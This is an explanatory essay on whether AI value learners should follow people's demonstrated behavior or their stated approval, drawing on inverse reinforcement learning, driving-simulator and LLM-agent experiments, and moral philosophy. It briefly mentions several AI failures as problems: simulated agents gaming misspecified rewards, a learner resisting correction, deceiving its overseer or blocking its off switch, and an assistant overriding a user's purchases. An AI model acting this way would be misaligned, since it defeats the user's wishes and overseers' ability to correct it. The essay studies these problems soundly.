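# When a person's demonstrations and endorsements conflict: which should a value learner follow?

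## Demonstrations, endorsements and a driving experiment in which they part

A value learner is a system that infers a person's preferences from evidence and acts on the result. Engineers use such systems because people find it hard to write down what they want in a form that a machine can optimize. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) recall two attempts that went wrong. A simulated robot told to slide a block learned to slide the entire table instead, and a simulated car rewarded for high speed on the highway learned to spin in circles. A value learner instead takes its objective from the person, who can supply it in more than one way.

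A demonstration is behavior the person performs, which the learner treats as a sign of what the person wants. For example, a commuter drives to work while the car records its speed, braking and distance from other cars. An endorsement is the person's approval of behavior shown to them, including behavior a system has generated. The commuter might sit in the passenger seat and rate the ride, or watch two rides and pick one. Developers use both. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) cite ALVINN, a 1988 autonomous driving system that learned by mimicking human drivers, and review the training of today's language models, which uses example behavior and people's preference ratings.

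Whether a value learner follows demonstrations or endorsements matters mainly when the two conflict, as when a person drives one way but approves of driving another way.

### From behavior to a reward function

A learner that works from demonstrations has to infer what a person wants from what they did, usually through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is, and searches for behavior that scores well. IRL starts from the behavior and infers the reward function that best explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior.

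Real people are not optimal, so most researchers soften that last condition. Under the Boltzmann choice model, a person picks better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it for a person who picks option c from some set of options:

P(c | R) = exp(β × R(c)) / Σ exp(β × R(c′))

Here R is a candidate reward function, and the sum runs over every option c′ that the person could have picked. The number β measures reliability. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all of the probability. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying its prior belief in each candidate R by the probability that R gives to the observed choice:

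P(R | c) ∝ P(c | R) × P(R)

In an invented example, a driver can leave a short gap or a long gap behind the car in front. The learner starts with equal confidence in two reward functions, a hurried one that gives the short gap 1 and the long gap 0, and a cautious one with the numbers swapped. With β = 1, a hurried driver leaves the short gap 73% of the time and a cautious driver 27%, so seeing one short gap raises the learner's confidence in the hurried reward to 73%. Five in a row raise it above 99%. With β = 3, one short gap is enough to raise it to 95%. The choice of β therefore strongly affects how fast the learner becomes confident, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian IRL methods still leave that choice to the designer.

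Endorsements fit the same formula. When a person compares two rides, the set of options is just those two rides, whereas for a demonstration it is every route and maneuver the person might have driven. Jeon and colleagues treat plain approval similarly, taking a thumbs-up as evidence that the behavior was at least as good as the person expected. So if the driver with the short gaps later picks the long-gap ride from the passenger seat, the learner can add that choice to its evidence. But with one reward function for both seats and this model of choice, it can only explain the disagreement as noise, and in the example the five drives outweigh the one rating. Palan and colleagues give demonstrations and comparisons separate β values, which lets a designer weight one kind of evidence more heavily, but someone still has to know which kind deserves more weight.

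### The assumption that causes the trouble

All of this assumes that people's behavior is roughly optimal for what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) still describe this as the standing assumption of IRL, and call it a big limitation when people are still learning, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a full account of how preferences produce behavior would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioral psychology. Most IRL algorithms instead assume some form of noisy optimality.

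Skalse and Abate observe that an engineer who only wants to copy a person's behavior can use any reward function that reproduces it, even if it doesn't match the person's real preferences. A value learner needs the real preferences, because it acts on the inferred reward in situations the person never demonstrated. In those situations, two reward functions that agree on everything observed so far may lead to different actions. Skalse and Abate treat this ambiguity as a problem in its own right, since under most models of behavior several reward functions fit the same behavior equally well.

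The optimality assumption can be split into two parts, competence and purpose. Competence means that the person more or less manages to do what they are trying to do. Purpose means that they want the system to pursue the same aim on their behalf. The parameter β deals only with competence. Suppose the driver leaves short gaps every morning, out of habit or because they are late, but would still want an autonomous car to hang back. The learner still settles on the hurried reward and becomes more certain of it with each further morning. Lowering β slows this down but doesn't change which reward the learner settles on. At β = 0.2, it takes twenty-five short gaps to have the effect of five at β = 1.

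An error model is the learner's assumption about how a person's behavior or judgment departs from what they want. The Boltzmann model is a very simple one that accounts for slips but doesn't account for someone who departs from their own wishes in the same direction every day. Researchers have built richer error models that do. Palan and colleagues argue, based on a driving experiment, that even good demonstrations may fail to describe how the person wants the robot to behave.

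### The driving experiment

Before 2017, researchers who wanted to personalize autonomous cars mostly assumed that a car should learn its owner's driving style, whether aggressive or defensive. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* They recruited fifteen students, twelve aged 18 to 24 and three aged 30 or 31, with an average of about five and a half years of driving experience.

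In the first session each student drove a simulator, which consisted of a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. After some practice they drove a 9.6-mile track with fourteen driving tasks on it, under instructions to drive as they would on real roads. At a later date they came back as passengers. Now the simulated car drove itself through a selection of the same tasks, which the researchers had grouped into four:

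- The car ahead slows down, which forces a lane change and then a merge back.
- The same happens while another car approaches fast in the next lane, and the merge back is into a steady stream of traffic.
- The car approaches a stop light and then turns left on green.
- The car turns right on green without stopping.

The students rode through each task once in each of four styles, in random order. One ride replayed the student's own driving from the first session, and another replayed a different participant's. The other two used an aggressive and a defensive style, which the researchers created by demonstration. The researchers didn't tell the students that any of the rides was theirs, and avoided the phrase "driving style" throughout.

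In pilot runs, people had recognized their own driving by its quirks, such as stopping too early because the brake was stiff. To keep the students from doing the same, Basu and colleagues adjusted the controls, changed the scenery, reshuffled the tasks and smoothed out the side-to-side wobble on the expressway stretches. The smoothing did not change the distances between cars, which were a large part of what the researchers meant by style.

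After the rides for each task, the students rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, preference for everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also computed a defensiveness score for each style from measurements such as following distance, braking distance and speed through a turn. Thirteen of the fifteen students scored between the aggressive and defensive reference cars overall.

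Nine of the fifteen students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. The other six never did, whereas someone choosing at random among four styles would pick their own on all four tasks about once in 256 tries. Ties in the ratings complicate the comparison, but the demonstrations seem to have been a decent guide for a sizable minority.

The main result is that, overall, students preferred styles that were significantly more defensive than their own driving (p = .012). This should be treated cautiously for two reasons. First, Basu and colleagues counted each task as a separate data point, and when a student gave top marks to several styles, they counted each of those too, so about sixty data points came from only fifteen people. One person's ratings tend to resemble each other, and a test that treats them as independent usually overstates how firm the result is. Second,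 the effect varied by task and was significant in only two of the four, the lane change with a fast car approaching and the left turn at the light.

On the plain lane change, the students on average preferred a car that drove less defensively than they had. Several had driven that task more defensively than the reference car meant to represent defensive driving, and they preferred the reference car to their own driving. One of them complained that a replay of their own driving left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably." The size of the gap between how the students drove and how they wanted the car to drive, and sometimes its direction, depended on the maneuver, so the experiment does not show that people always want a car to drive more cautiously than they do.

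On each task, between 80 and 93% of the students preferred the style they believed was closest to their own. Across tasks, the defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated .86 with that of the style they believed was theirs. But these beliefs were often wrong. Believed and actual style correlated only .40, and on each task 46 to 67% of the students failed to identify their own driving. Basu and colleagues concluded that users want a car that drives the way they *think* they drive.

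| What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Preferred style and own style | Preferred style more defensive overall (p = .012); significant on two of four tasks |
| Preferred style and the style students believed was theirs | Correlation of .86 |
| Believed style and actual style | Correlation of .40 |
| Students who misidentified their own style | 46 to 67%, depending on the task |

A correlation of .40 is low for something people do every week, but it is some way above zero, and guessing among four styles would have been wrong about 75% of the time. The students knew their own driving style only roughly. On the two tasks with a significant effect, several thought they drove more defensively than they did, but on the plain lane change several thought they drove slightly more aggressively than they did.

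Fifteen students at a simulator are a thin basis for claims about drivers in general. The simulator gave no sensation of motion, so hard stops and fast turns caused no physical discomfort, and the researchers concede that this may have dulled the sense of speed. They also concede that the students had only four styles to choose from, so the one they preferred may not be the one they would have asked for. And since the two reference styles were individual recordings, a student who rated one highest may have liked something about it other than its caution. Basu (2019), in *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, the dissertation that grew out of the project, calls the study a "preliminary proof of concept," which seems about right. Later driving studies have not settled the matter. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*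 (2026) reports that some find that drivers prefer a style like their own and others that they prefer a more defensive one.

The driving study is also limited as evidence about value learners because the students judged replays of human driving. A value learner would infer a reward function and then optimize it, possibly producing driving that no human ever recorded, and we can't tell from people's approval of a replay whether they would approve of such driving. Palan and colleagues came closer to testing this by having fifteen users train a physical robot arm and judge the resulting behavior. The users rated the behavior as closer to what they wanted when the robot had learned from demonstrations and comparisons together than when it had learned by a standard IRL method. But steering a robot arm by remote control is awkward, so clumsy demonstrations could account for much of that difference.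 This is less of a concern in the driving study, where the students already knew how to drive.

Because of this result, Basu spent the rest of her dissertation on learning from comparisons, without demonstrations. That choice follows if a person's rating as a passenger is a better guide to what they want than their own driving, but the experiment is also consistent with other views.

### Four readings and four positions

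A student might leave short gaps to the car ahead when driving and then, as a passenger, give the highest rating to the ride with long gaps. There are at least four possible explanations.

- The rating expresses a considered value. At the wheel the student drives out of habit and haste, and only from the passenger seat do they attend to what they would stand by. The endorsement is then close to a reflective preference, one the person would keep after informed and careful thought. It might also be an aspirational preference, one the person is trying to acquire but does not yet reliably act on.
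- The rating expresses a flattering self-image. Self-image bias is the tendency to judge oneself, and behavior taken to be one's own, more favorably than the facts warrant. A student who believes they are a careful driver may choose the careful ride because it looks like them. The correlation of .86 fits this reading, but it fits equally well with students who liked a ride first and then claimed it as their own.
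- The rating expresses ignorance of consequences. The expressway rides lasted about four minutes and the city rides less than two. Nobody arrived late for anything, and nobody spent a winter watching other cars slip into the gap. A student who had lived with the defensive car might want the short gaps back.
- The situation has changed. A driver knows when the brakes are about to come on and a passenger does not, so the same person can want short gaps in one seat and long gaps in the other without being wrong in either. Basu and colleagues based their hypothesis on this difference, and they cite earlier work in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control of the car.

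Several of these readings may hold at once, even for the same student, and the experiment couldn't separate them. Students were never told which ride was theirs and asked to rate the rides again, nor did they live with their choice for a month. But what a value learner should do depends on which readings hold. If the rating is a considered value, the learner should follow it. If it reflects vanity or ignorance, the driving may be the better evidence. If the situation has changed, the driving and the rating apply to different circumstances and don't conflict.

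There are four positions on what the learner should do. It can follow the demonstrations, on the grounds that people reveal what they want when they act and live with the consequences. It can follow the endorsements, on the grounds that people should get the behavior they approve of, whatever their own habits. It can treat both as fallible evidence about a preference that neither reveals directly, and use an error model for each to decide how far to trust it. Or it can practice deference, which means letting the person's decision stand, or asking for one, instead of acting on its own estimate of what they want.

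## The case for following what people do

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people choose, from stated preferences, which they take from what people say. A learner that follows demonstrations relies on revealed preferences. The commuter leaves short gaps, so the car should too, however highly the commuter rated the careful ride. Defenders of this position can accept that people make mistakes, but they claim that when conduct and approval conflict, conduct is safer to follow until someone has good evidence that it was a mistake.

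### Choices have to be paid for

A commuter who keeps a short gap behind the car ahead accepts some risk of a collision, and one who keeps a long gap arrives a little later. Both have accepted these consequences for years, though they could have changed how they drive on any morning. A passenger gives up nothing by rating a ride seven out of seven, so other motives, such as wanting to seem careful, can easily determine the rating.

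In an invented example, the commuter values short gaps at 1 and values giving the careful answer on a questionnaire at 0.1, because it is pleasant to seem careful. If the answer determined how the commuter's car drove, the commuter would lose 1 and gain 0.1 by giving the careful answer, and so would admit to liking short gaps. But if the answer has only a one-in-fifty chance of affecting any car they ride in, the expected loss falls to 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 gained, so the commuter gives the careful answer.

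Philosophers have a related reason to doubt a person's stated judgment when their conduct contradicts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* describes Joseph, who freely chooses one option although he supposedly judges another to be better all things considered. We might suspect that Joseph prefers the option he chose and merely thinks that most people would choose the other one or call it better. The commuter's praise for the careful ride may likewise reflect a belief about what most people would choose or praise, rather than the commuter's own preference.

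This argument applies only to approval that changes nothing. A commuter who picks a driving style from a menu in their own car will ride in that style every day, so the consequences affect that choice as much as any other, provided the commuter considers them when choosing. The argument also gives little support to the demonstrations in the driving experiment, because nobody could get hurt or arrive late in the simulator. It applies best to a record of someone's real commutes. Even there, the effort or risk an action involves can hide what a person would want from a machine. Someone who lives on takeaways because they are too tired to cook may be delighted to have a robot cook for them.

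### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

An experienced driver explaining how they decide when to pull into traffic will probably leave out much of what they respond to, such as the wet road, the slope, or an approaching van drifting toward its exit. Their driving still reflects these things. If people know more than they can say, a learner can pick up things by watching them that it would miss by questioning them.

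Psychologists have long had evidence that people's accounts of themselves are patchy. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many experiments in which behavior changed but self-reports did not. In one, volunteers took a series of painful electric shocks while doing a learning task, and the experimenter then asked them to repeat it. Some heard a good reason, and others heard that the experimenter was more or less just curious. Those with the poor reason showed weaker skin responses to the second round of shocks and learned better, as if they had decided that the shocks weren't so bad, but they did not report significantly less pain than the others.

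In the paper's best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behavior using everyday theories about what causes what. These explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but not otherwise.

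The stocking study also creates a problem for following behavior. The pairs were identical, so the shoppers' choices could not have reflected a difference in quality. A learner that took those choices at face value would mistake a position bias that the shoppers couldn't report for a preference for stockings on the right.

An endorsement also requires less than Nisbett and Wilson tested. They asked people to explain their choices, whereas a passenger can tell that they like a ride without knowing why. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a similar point about the stockings, arguing that ignorance of what caused a decision is different from ignorance of the deciding itself. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

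Newer evidence is more favorable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two movies, with nine attributes listed for each option. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in a study of movies. When asked to predict the correlation for homes, 147 decision scientists guessed .44 on average. Participants also described their own weights more accurately than observers who saw the same choices and earned money for accuracy, which suggests that participants were not just inferring their weights from their choices.

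However, accuracy varied from near perfect to worse than chance, and participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose. The researchers had also described all nine attributes to them, whereas a driver waiting to pull out gets no such description. The argument from unspoken knowledge therefore seems strong for practiced skills but much weaker for deliberate choices between options that someone has already described.

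### An experiment with choices and instructions

If people know more than they can say, an AI agent should serve them better after seeing their choices than after reading their instructions. Ellis and Huang (2026) tested this in *Should I State or Should I Show?* with 267 US adults recruited online.

Each subject first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. The lotteries paid different sums with different probabilities. Subjects then had to spend at least a minute writing instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and they could look back at their own choices as they wrote. Next they chose from 13 new pairs, without knowing that the researchers would use these choices to score the agents. The researchers built two agents for each subject from Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic language model. They gave one agent the subject's first 13 choices and the other the subject's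 instructions. The bonus payment could depend on either agent's choices or on the subject's own, so subjects had a reason to choose and write carefully.

| What the agent knew about the subject | Later choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from the subject's 13 choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 choices | 74% |

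Choices had a statistically solid lead over instructions (p < .001), but it amounted to less than half a question out of 13. The gains over an agent that knew nothing were larger, at nine points for choices and six for instructions. Two choices were enough to match the instructions, as long as they did not come from the easiest questions. A standard economic model of risk preferences, which the researchers fitted to the same 13 choices, scored 75%, so Claude seems to have got about as much out of the choices as economists would.

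The results varied a lot between subjects. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Choices had a larger advantage among subjects who broke a standard rule of rational choice. For example, some people prefer a sure prize to an 80% chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. This violates expected utility theory, the usual account of rational choice under risk, because the second pair of options is the first with both chances divided by four. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four similar reversals in each subject. The two methods did not differ significantly for subjects with no reversals, and the advantage of choices was about six points larger for subjects with all four.

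The third row of the table helps to explain why the instructions did worse. Claude's descriptions, at 73%, were statistically indistinguishable from the choices themselves. Words could therefore carry nearly all of the useful information, and the subjects had trouble finding the right ones. This supports a mild version of the argument from unspoken knowledge, in which people struggle to describe their preferences but something else can describe them from their behavior. (When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions, they did no better than the subjects' own instructions, so the skill of the writer matters.)

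Subjects were also poor judges of which method suited them. Before the second part, they decided whether an agent would act for them based on their choices or their instructions. Among subjects whose two agents differed in accuracy, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not distinguishable from chance (p = .133).

Ellis and Huang then gave an agent both the choices and the instructions, and looked at the questions on which the two separate agents had disagreed. Claude sided with the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49% of the time. The researchers think this fits what outsiders know about how the two companies train their models, but they didn't test that explanation. Neither source deserved automatic trust on these questions. Each question had only two possible answers, so exactly one agent was right whenever the two disagreed. Claude's two agents disagreed on 25% of questions,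 and the one given the choices was three points more accurate overall, so it was right in roughly 14 of every 25 disagreements and the one given the instructions was right in the other 11.

"Right" here only means that the agent matched what the subject later chose. Ellis and Huang thus assume that behavior is the standard, so their experiment can't show that it should be. An agent scores higher for repeating a mistake that the subject would disown on reflection than for following the subject's sounder instructions. This matters most for the people with reversals. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But a subject shown their own reversal might equally call it a mistake, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when choices and statements diverge because of impatience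 or a wish to look good, it may be unclear what the person truly prefers.

Written instructions are also a poor substitute for endorsements. The subjects wrote general rules without seeing what an agent would do with them. Nobody showed them two agents' picks and asked which they preferred, and people may well recognize a good pick more easily than they can describe one. The experiment also does not test the claim that approval is less reliable because it is free, since money depended on the instructions as well as on the choices.

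The experiment supports only a fairly narrow, practical conclusion. Someone who wants an agent to predict their next choice between similar gambles should probably show it a few of their past choices, even if they think they can explain how they choose.

### When conduct is better than the judgment that condemns it

A person's judgment can be sincere and careful but still worse than what they do. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) takes an example from Mark Twain's novel. Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him. Jim belongs to Miss Watson by the principles Huck grew up with, and helping him escape is a kind of theft from a woman who never did Huck any harm. Huck decides to turn Jim in, and immediately feels better.

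Huck sets off in the canoe to turn Jim in, while Jim calls after him that he is the only friend Jim has. Two men hunting for runaways then ask Huck whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to give Jim up, can't get the words out, and tells them the man is white. Afterwards he blames his own weakness. Bennett points out that every reason Huck can think of favors turning Jim in, and only his feeling for his friend weighs against it.

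Huck would have sincerely endorsed handing Jim over, so a value learner that followed his endorsement rather than his conduct would have helped return Jim to slavery instead of helping him escape.

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly defends a similar view about rationality. In a passage from *Unprincipled Virtue*, quoted in the blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009), she argues that an agent is sometimes "more rational for acting against her better judgment," because the judgment itself may be badly irrational, in which case failing to live up to it is the smaller fault. Another blog post, *acting rationally* (2019), summarizes a case from a paper Arpaly published in 2000. Emily, a graduate student, is convinced that she should finish her doctorate, but she grows restless and unhappy and eventually quits without ever concluding that she should quit. Arpaly holds that Emily may have quit rationally,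 because her unhappiness was a response to good reasons that she had ignored when she deliberated.

Emily is probably the more useful example for a value learner. Huck's dilemma is mainly about what is right rather than what he wants, and we side with his conduct because we already know that slavery is wrong. A learner that had only Huck's behavior and opinions would not know that. Huck lying to the two men would look to it much like a smoker lighting up after swearing off cigarettes, since both act against their own sincere judgment.

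Bennett doesn't recommend trusting conduct in general. He compares Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who by his own account felt ordinary sympathy and overcame it to carry out mass murder. Himmler acted on his principles, so his conduct was as bad as they were. Bennett values Huck's sympathy, but sympathy shows up in a person's conduct only when it overrides their principles. He doesn't give sympathy a "blank cheque" either. A mother who cannot bear her sick child's screams might wrongly keep the doctor away out of sympathy. Bennett also thinks that people need principles for the times when their feelings fail them, such as when they are angry or depressed. He would rather that people revise their principles when they see what those principles lead to, which Huck never considers doing.

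*Can there be 'unprincipled virtue'?* (2007), a commentary on Arpaly's book, disputes her reading of cases like Huck's. It argues that she confuses unknowingly responding to what makes an action right with having an incomplete, provisional commitment to a principle. If Huck has such a commitment, he already partly holds a better principle than the one he recites, and patient questioning might bring it out. His considered judgment would then be better evidence than his first answer on the raft. Either way, such cases show that conduct can be wiser than a sincere endorsement, but not how often this happens.

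### Overriding people for their own good

Suppose a grocery-ordering assistant leaves out the crisps its user buys every week, on the theory that the user really wants to eat better. If the user then buys crisps on the way home, the assistant treats the purchase as another lapse. Nothing the user does can count as evidence against the theory, and whoever came up with it has considerable control over what the user eats.

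The anti-paternalist argument for following conduct is that no one can observe a "truer" preference behind a person's behavior, so designers can easily substitute what they think people should want, or what the company finds profitable. Some critics doubt that people have a hidden rational self with such preferences at all. Following conduct at least gives people a reliable way to object, because the system will have to adjust if they act differently.

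This argument against paternalism is in tension with the appeal to unspoken knowledge. As Morris and colleagues point out, the idea that people are largely unaware of why they choose helped to motivate nudges, which change how options are presented instead of helping people to improve their own choices. Anyone who uses Nisbett and Wilson to discredit what people say about themselves therefore also supports a premise used to justify paternalism. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may have more awareness of their everyday choices, and potentially more control over them, than the literature on nudging assumes. That supports the argument against paternalism, but it also makes ignoring what people say harder to justify.

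Following an endorsement is not always paternalistic. If the user had told the assistant to leave out the crisps and it bought them anyway because of the purchase history, it would be overriding its user. Researchers have also tested recommender systems built on ideal preferences that come from the users themselves. The anti-paternalist argument is strong against designers who decide what other people truly prefer, but much weaker when people state that preference themselves.

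### Habit, temptation and lack of skill

The main objection to following conduct is that people also act out of habit, give in to temptation, or lack the skill to do what they intend. A learner that follows conduct will copy this behavior too, perhaps more consistently than the person does. A smoker who is trying to quit sometimes resists buying cigarettes, but an assistant that has learned to keep them in stock will buy them every week.

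Defenders reply that anyone who wants to correct an error should first have to show that it is one. Further behavior can often show this, so the requirement excuses less bad behavior than it may seem to. If a beginner's driving changes steadily with practice, the early driving was probably clumsy. If a shopper still picks the pair of stockings on the far right after someone rearranges them, the shopper was choosing by position. Someone who throws away their cigarettes, or pays for an app that locks their phone at night, gives something up to stop themselves from smoking or scrolling later. These actions are also behavior, so a learner can weigh them against the smoking or the scrolling without asking for anyone's endorsement.

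A settled habit is much harder to catch this way. A commuter who has left short gaps for twenty years does it smoothly and takes no steps to stop. If it is a mistake, the only sign may be what they say as a passenger. Refusing to count those comments as evidence makes the habit impossible to correct, which is the same flaw the anti-paternalist found in the grocery assistant's theory. But a defender who counts them has to say how much approval outweighs twenty years of driving, and can no longer simply tell the learner to follow what people do.

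## The case for following what people endorse

Defenders of endorsement think a commuter's one remark as a passenger is a verdict on their twenty years of driving, so a value learner shouldn't weigh the two against each other. They think the driving only shows what the commuter is used to. We already rely on what people approve of when we call behavior a bad habit or a lapse, because we mean that it falls short of something the person would stand by.

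A verdict can mean several things, though. The commuter may be expressing momentary approval because they enjoyed the ride. They may have a reflective preference for long gaps, one they would still hold after seeing the crash figures, arriving later for a month and thinking it over carefully. Or they may have an aspirational preference, because they are trying to become a patient driver. A rating button collects momentary approval, but the best arguments for following endorsements are about reflective and aspirational preferences.

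### Wanting to want something else

Much of the philosophical support for this position goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, which starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act.

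Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug and takes it, but wants to resist the craving. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's description of the craving as "a force other than his own." Frankfurt contrasts this addict with a "wanton," who has the same craving and doesn't care whether he resists it.

If two addicts buy the same drug on the same days, a learner that uses only their purchases will infer the same reward function for each and keep supplying both. To tell them apart, it would need data on what they think of the craving, or on other behavior, such as one of them repeatedly flushing the drug down the toilet.

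However, it isn't obvious why a desire should carry more weight because it is about another desire. Suppose a teenager wants to stop enjoying pop music because classmates make fun of it. That is a second-order desire, but a music service would have little reason to obey it. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, argues that higher-order desires are "simply further desires, with no special 'authority'" unless the person also identifies with them. But Frankfurt had hoped to use those same desires to explain identification.

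Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, had already proposed separating desiring from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent with the racquet without seeing anything good in it. More often, people see some good in what they desire but desire it more strongly than they value it. Watson compares two men with sexual desires that neither wants to act on. One thinks that sex has value but that a celibate life would fulfill him more, so he gives something up by abstaining. The other gives up nothing by abstaining because he thinks his desires are the work of the devil.

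Both men would endorse abstinence, and a learner that recorded only their approval would treat them alike. But they need different reward functions, since sex has a positive value for the first man and none for the second. If celibacy became impossible, the first man would have a decent second choice. Watson also holds that what a person wants doesn't reveal whether the want is a value, because that depends on why they have it. The commuter might want the long-gap ride because they think people ought to drive that way, or because hard braking makes them queasy.

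Neither Frankfurt's account nor Watson's addresses where a person's values come from. Watson asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, whom the state has conditioned to be content, might have all the second-order volitions that Frankfurt requires. He concedes that his own account has the same problem. The problem becomes practical once a system can influence the approval it learns from.

### Values that people are still acquiring

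In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard writes about people who are trying to come to value something, such as a student in a music appreciation class. The student doesn't love the music yet, but she suspects that it contains something worth loving, though she can't say what. She keeps going partly for lesser reasons, such as the grade. Callard calls her deeper reason "proleptic," meaning that she acts on it now but expects to understand it properly only later.

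A music service could easily fail this student. She skips string quartets and plays pop, and if the service asked her to rate a quartet she had just heard, she might give it two stars. Asking her to think harder may not help, because she would be judging with the taste she is trying to outgrow. The evidence for recommending quartets is that she signed up for the class and says what she hopes to get from it. It matters whether an endorsement is reflective or aspirational because information and careful thought are enough to reveal a reflective preference, but the student has to spend time with the music before she can find out whether her aspiration was a good one.

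She might also find out that it wasn't. If she listens attentively for a year and still finds quartets dull, a service that keeps playing them makes the same mistake as the grocery assistant that treats every purchase of crisps as a lapse. A learner that supports an aspiration therefore has to let the person drop it.

### The better-informed self

Philosophers have also tried to say which endorsements count by asking what a better-informed version of the person would endorse. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable in a foreign country and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk will upset his stomach further. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has full and vivid knowledge of his body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.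 On this "ideal-advisor" view, a person's good is what a fully informed version of them would want their actual self to want.

The advisor chooses for the actual person, taking that person's limitations into account. Lonnie-Plus, for example, has no use for a guidebook but would want Lonnie to carry one.

David Lewis defends a related view of value in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989). He holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict may desire a drugged daze without valuing it. On his view, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible.

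A defender of endorsement can use this to explain why praise after a four-minute ride doesn't settle much, even though approval is still the standard. It also offers an answer to Watson, because an informed desire would get its authority from the information behind it rather than from its rank.

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that any advisor could have the information required. To compare two lives, the advisor has to know what each is like from the inside, and living one may prevent the advisor from knowing the other. For example, part of a sheltered religious life is not knowing what other lives are like, so an advisor who came to it after living worldlier lives would not experience it as the believer does. If the advisor forgot each life before starting the next, they would still have to remember all of them together at the end, and they might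 not arrive at a single stable ranking. Sobel also worries that someone who had known far richer lives might see the actual person's life as we see life after a severe brain injury.

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argues that so much information would change the advisor. What people take from an experience depends on their character, and living through every possible life would presumably change that character a great deal. The actual person might then have no more reason to accept the advisor's wishes than a well-informed stranger's.

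These objections seem decisive against relying on what people would endorse with complete information, but much weaker if people are given only a modest amount. The commuter could learn how often short gaps cause crashes and spend a month in the careful car without becoming someone else. But somebody has to choose what the commuter learns, and a designer who shows them crash videos will probably get a different endorsement than a designer who shows them how late they will be for work.

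### Choosing the action a person would approve

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, turned a version of this idea into a design in *Approval-directed agents* (2014). He imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and a machine, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

With inverse reinforcement learning, a slightly wrong reward function may lead the learner to act in ways the person would hate. The learner may also have a reason to resist correction, since correction would lower its expected score. Arthur chooses actions by how highly Hugh would rate them, so it has no goal of its own to protect. If Hugh would disapprove of Arthur deceiving him or blocking its off switch, those actions get a low rating and Arthur doesn't choose them.

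The design relies on how Hugh would rate an action "if he considered it at length." Hugh can't spend an hour on every action, so Arthur has to predict most of these considered ratings, and its training data may consist mainly of quick ones. If Hugh's quick and considered ratings differ in a consistent way, a machine trained only on the quick ones can't learn the difference. Even a small number of slow, well-informed ratings would therefore be valuable.

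Hugh may also fail to see why a good action is good. Christiano answers that Hugh can use machines like Arthur to help him evaluate actions. That would let him approve of cleverer plans, but his approval would depend partly on information from the machines.

### An experiment with actual and ideal preferences

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) built two recommendation systems, one for what people actually want to read and one for what they would ideally want to read. For instance, someone might be drawn to political clickbait but wish they preferred even-handed reporting.

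To train the systems, the researchers showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles. For each article, participants rated on a 100-point scale how much they would "actually" want to read it and how much they would "ideally" want to. They also rated how likely they were to read it now and to save it for later. The researchers then trained models to take a person's read-now and save-for-later answers on 42 of the articles and predict that person's actual and ideal ratings of the other ten.

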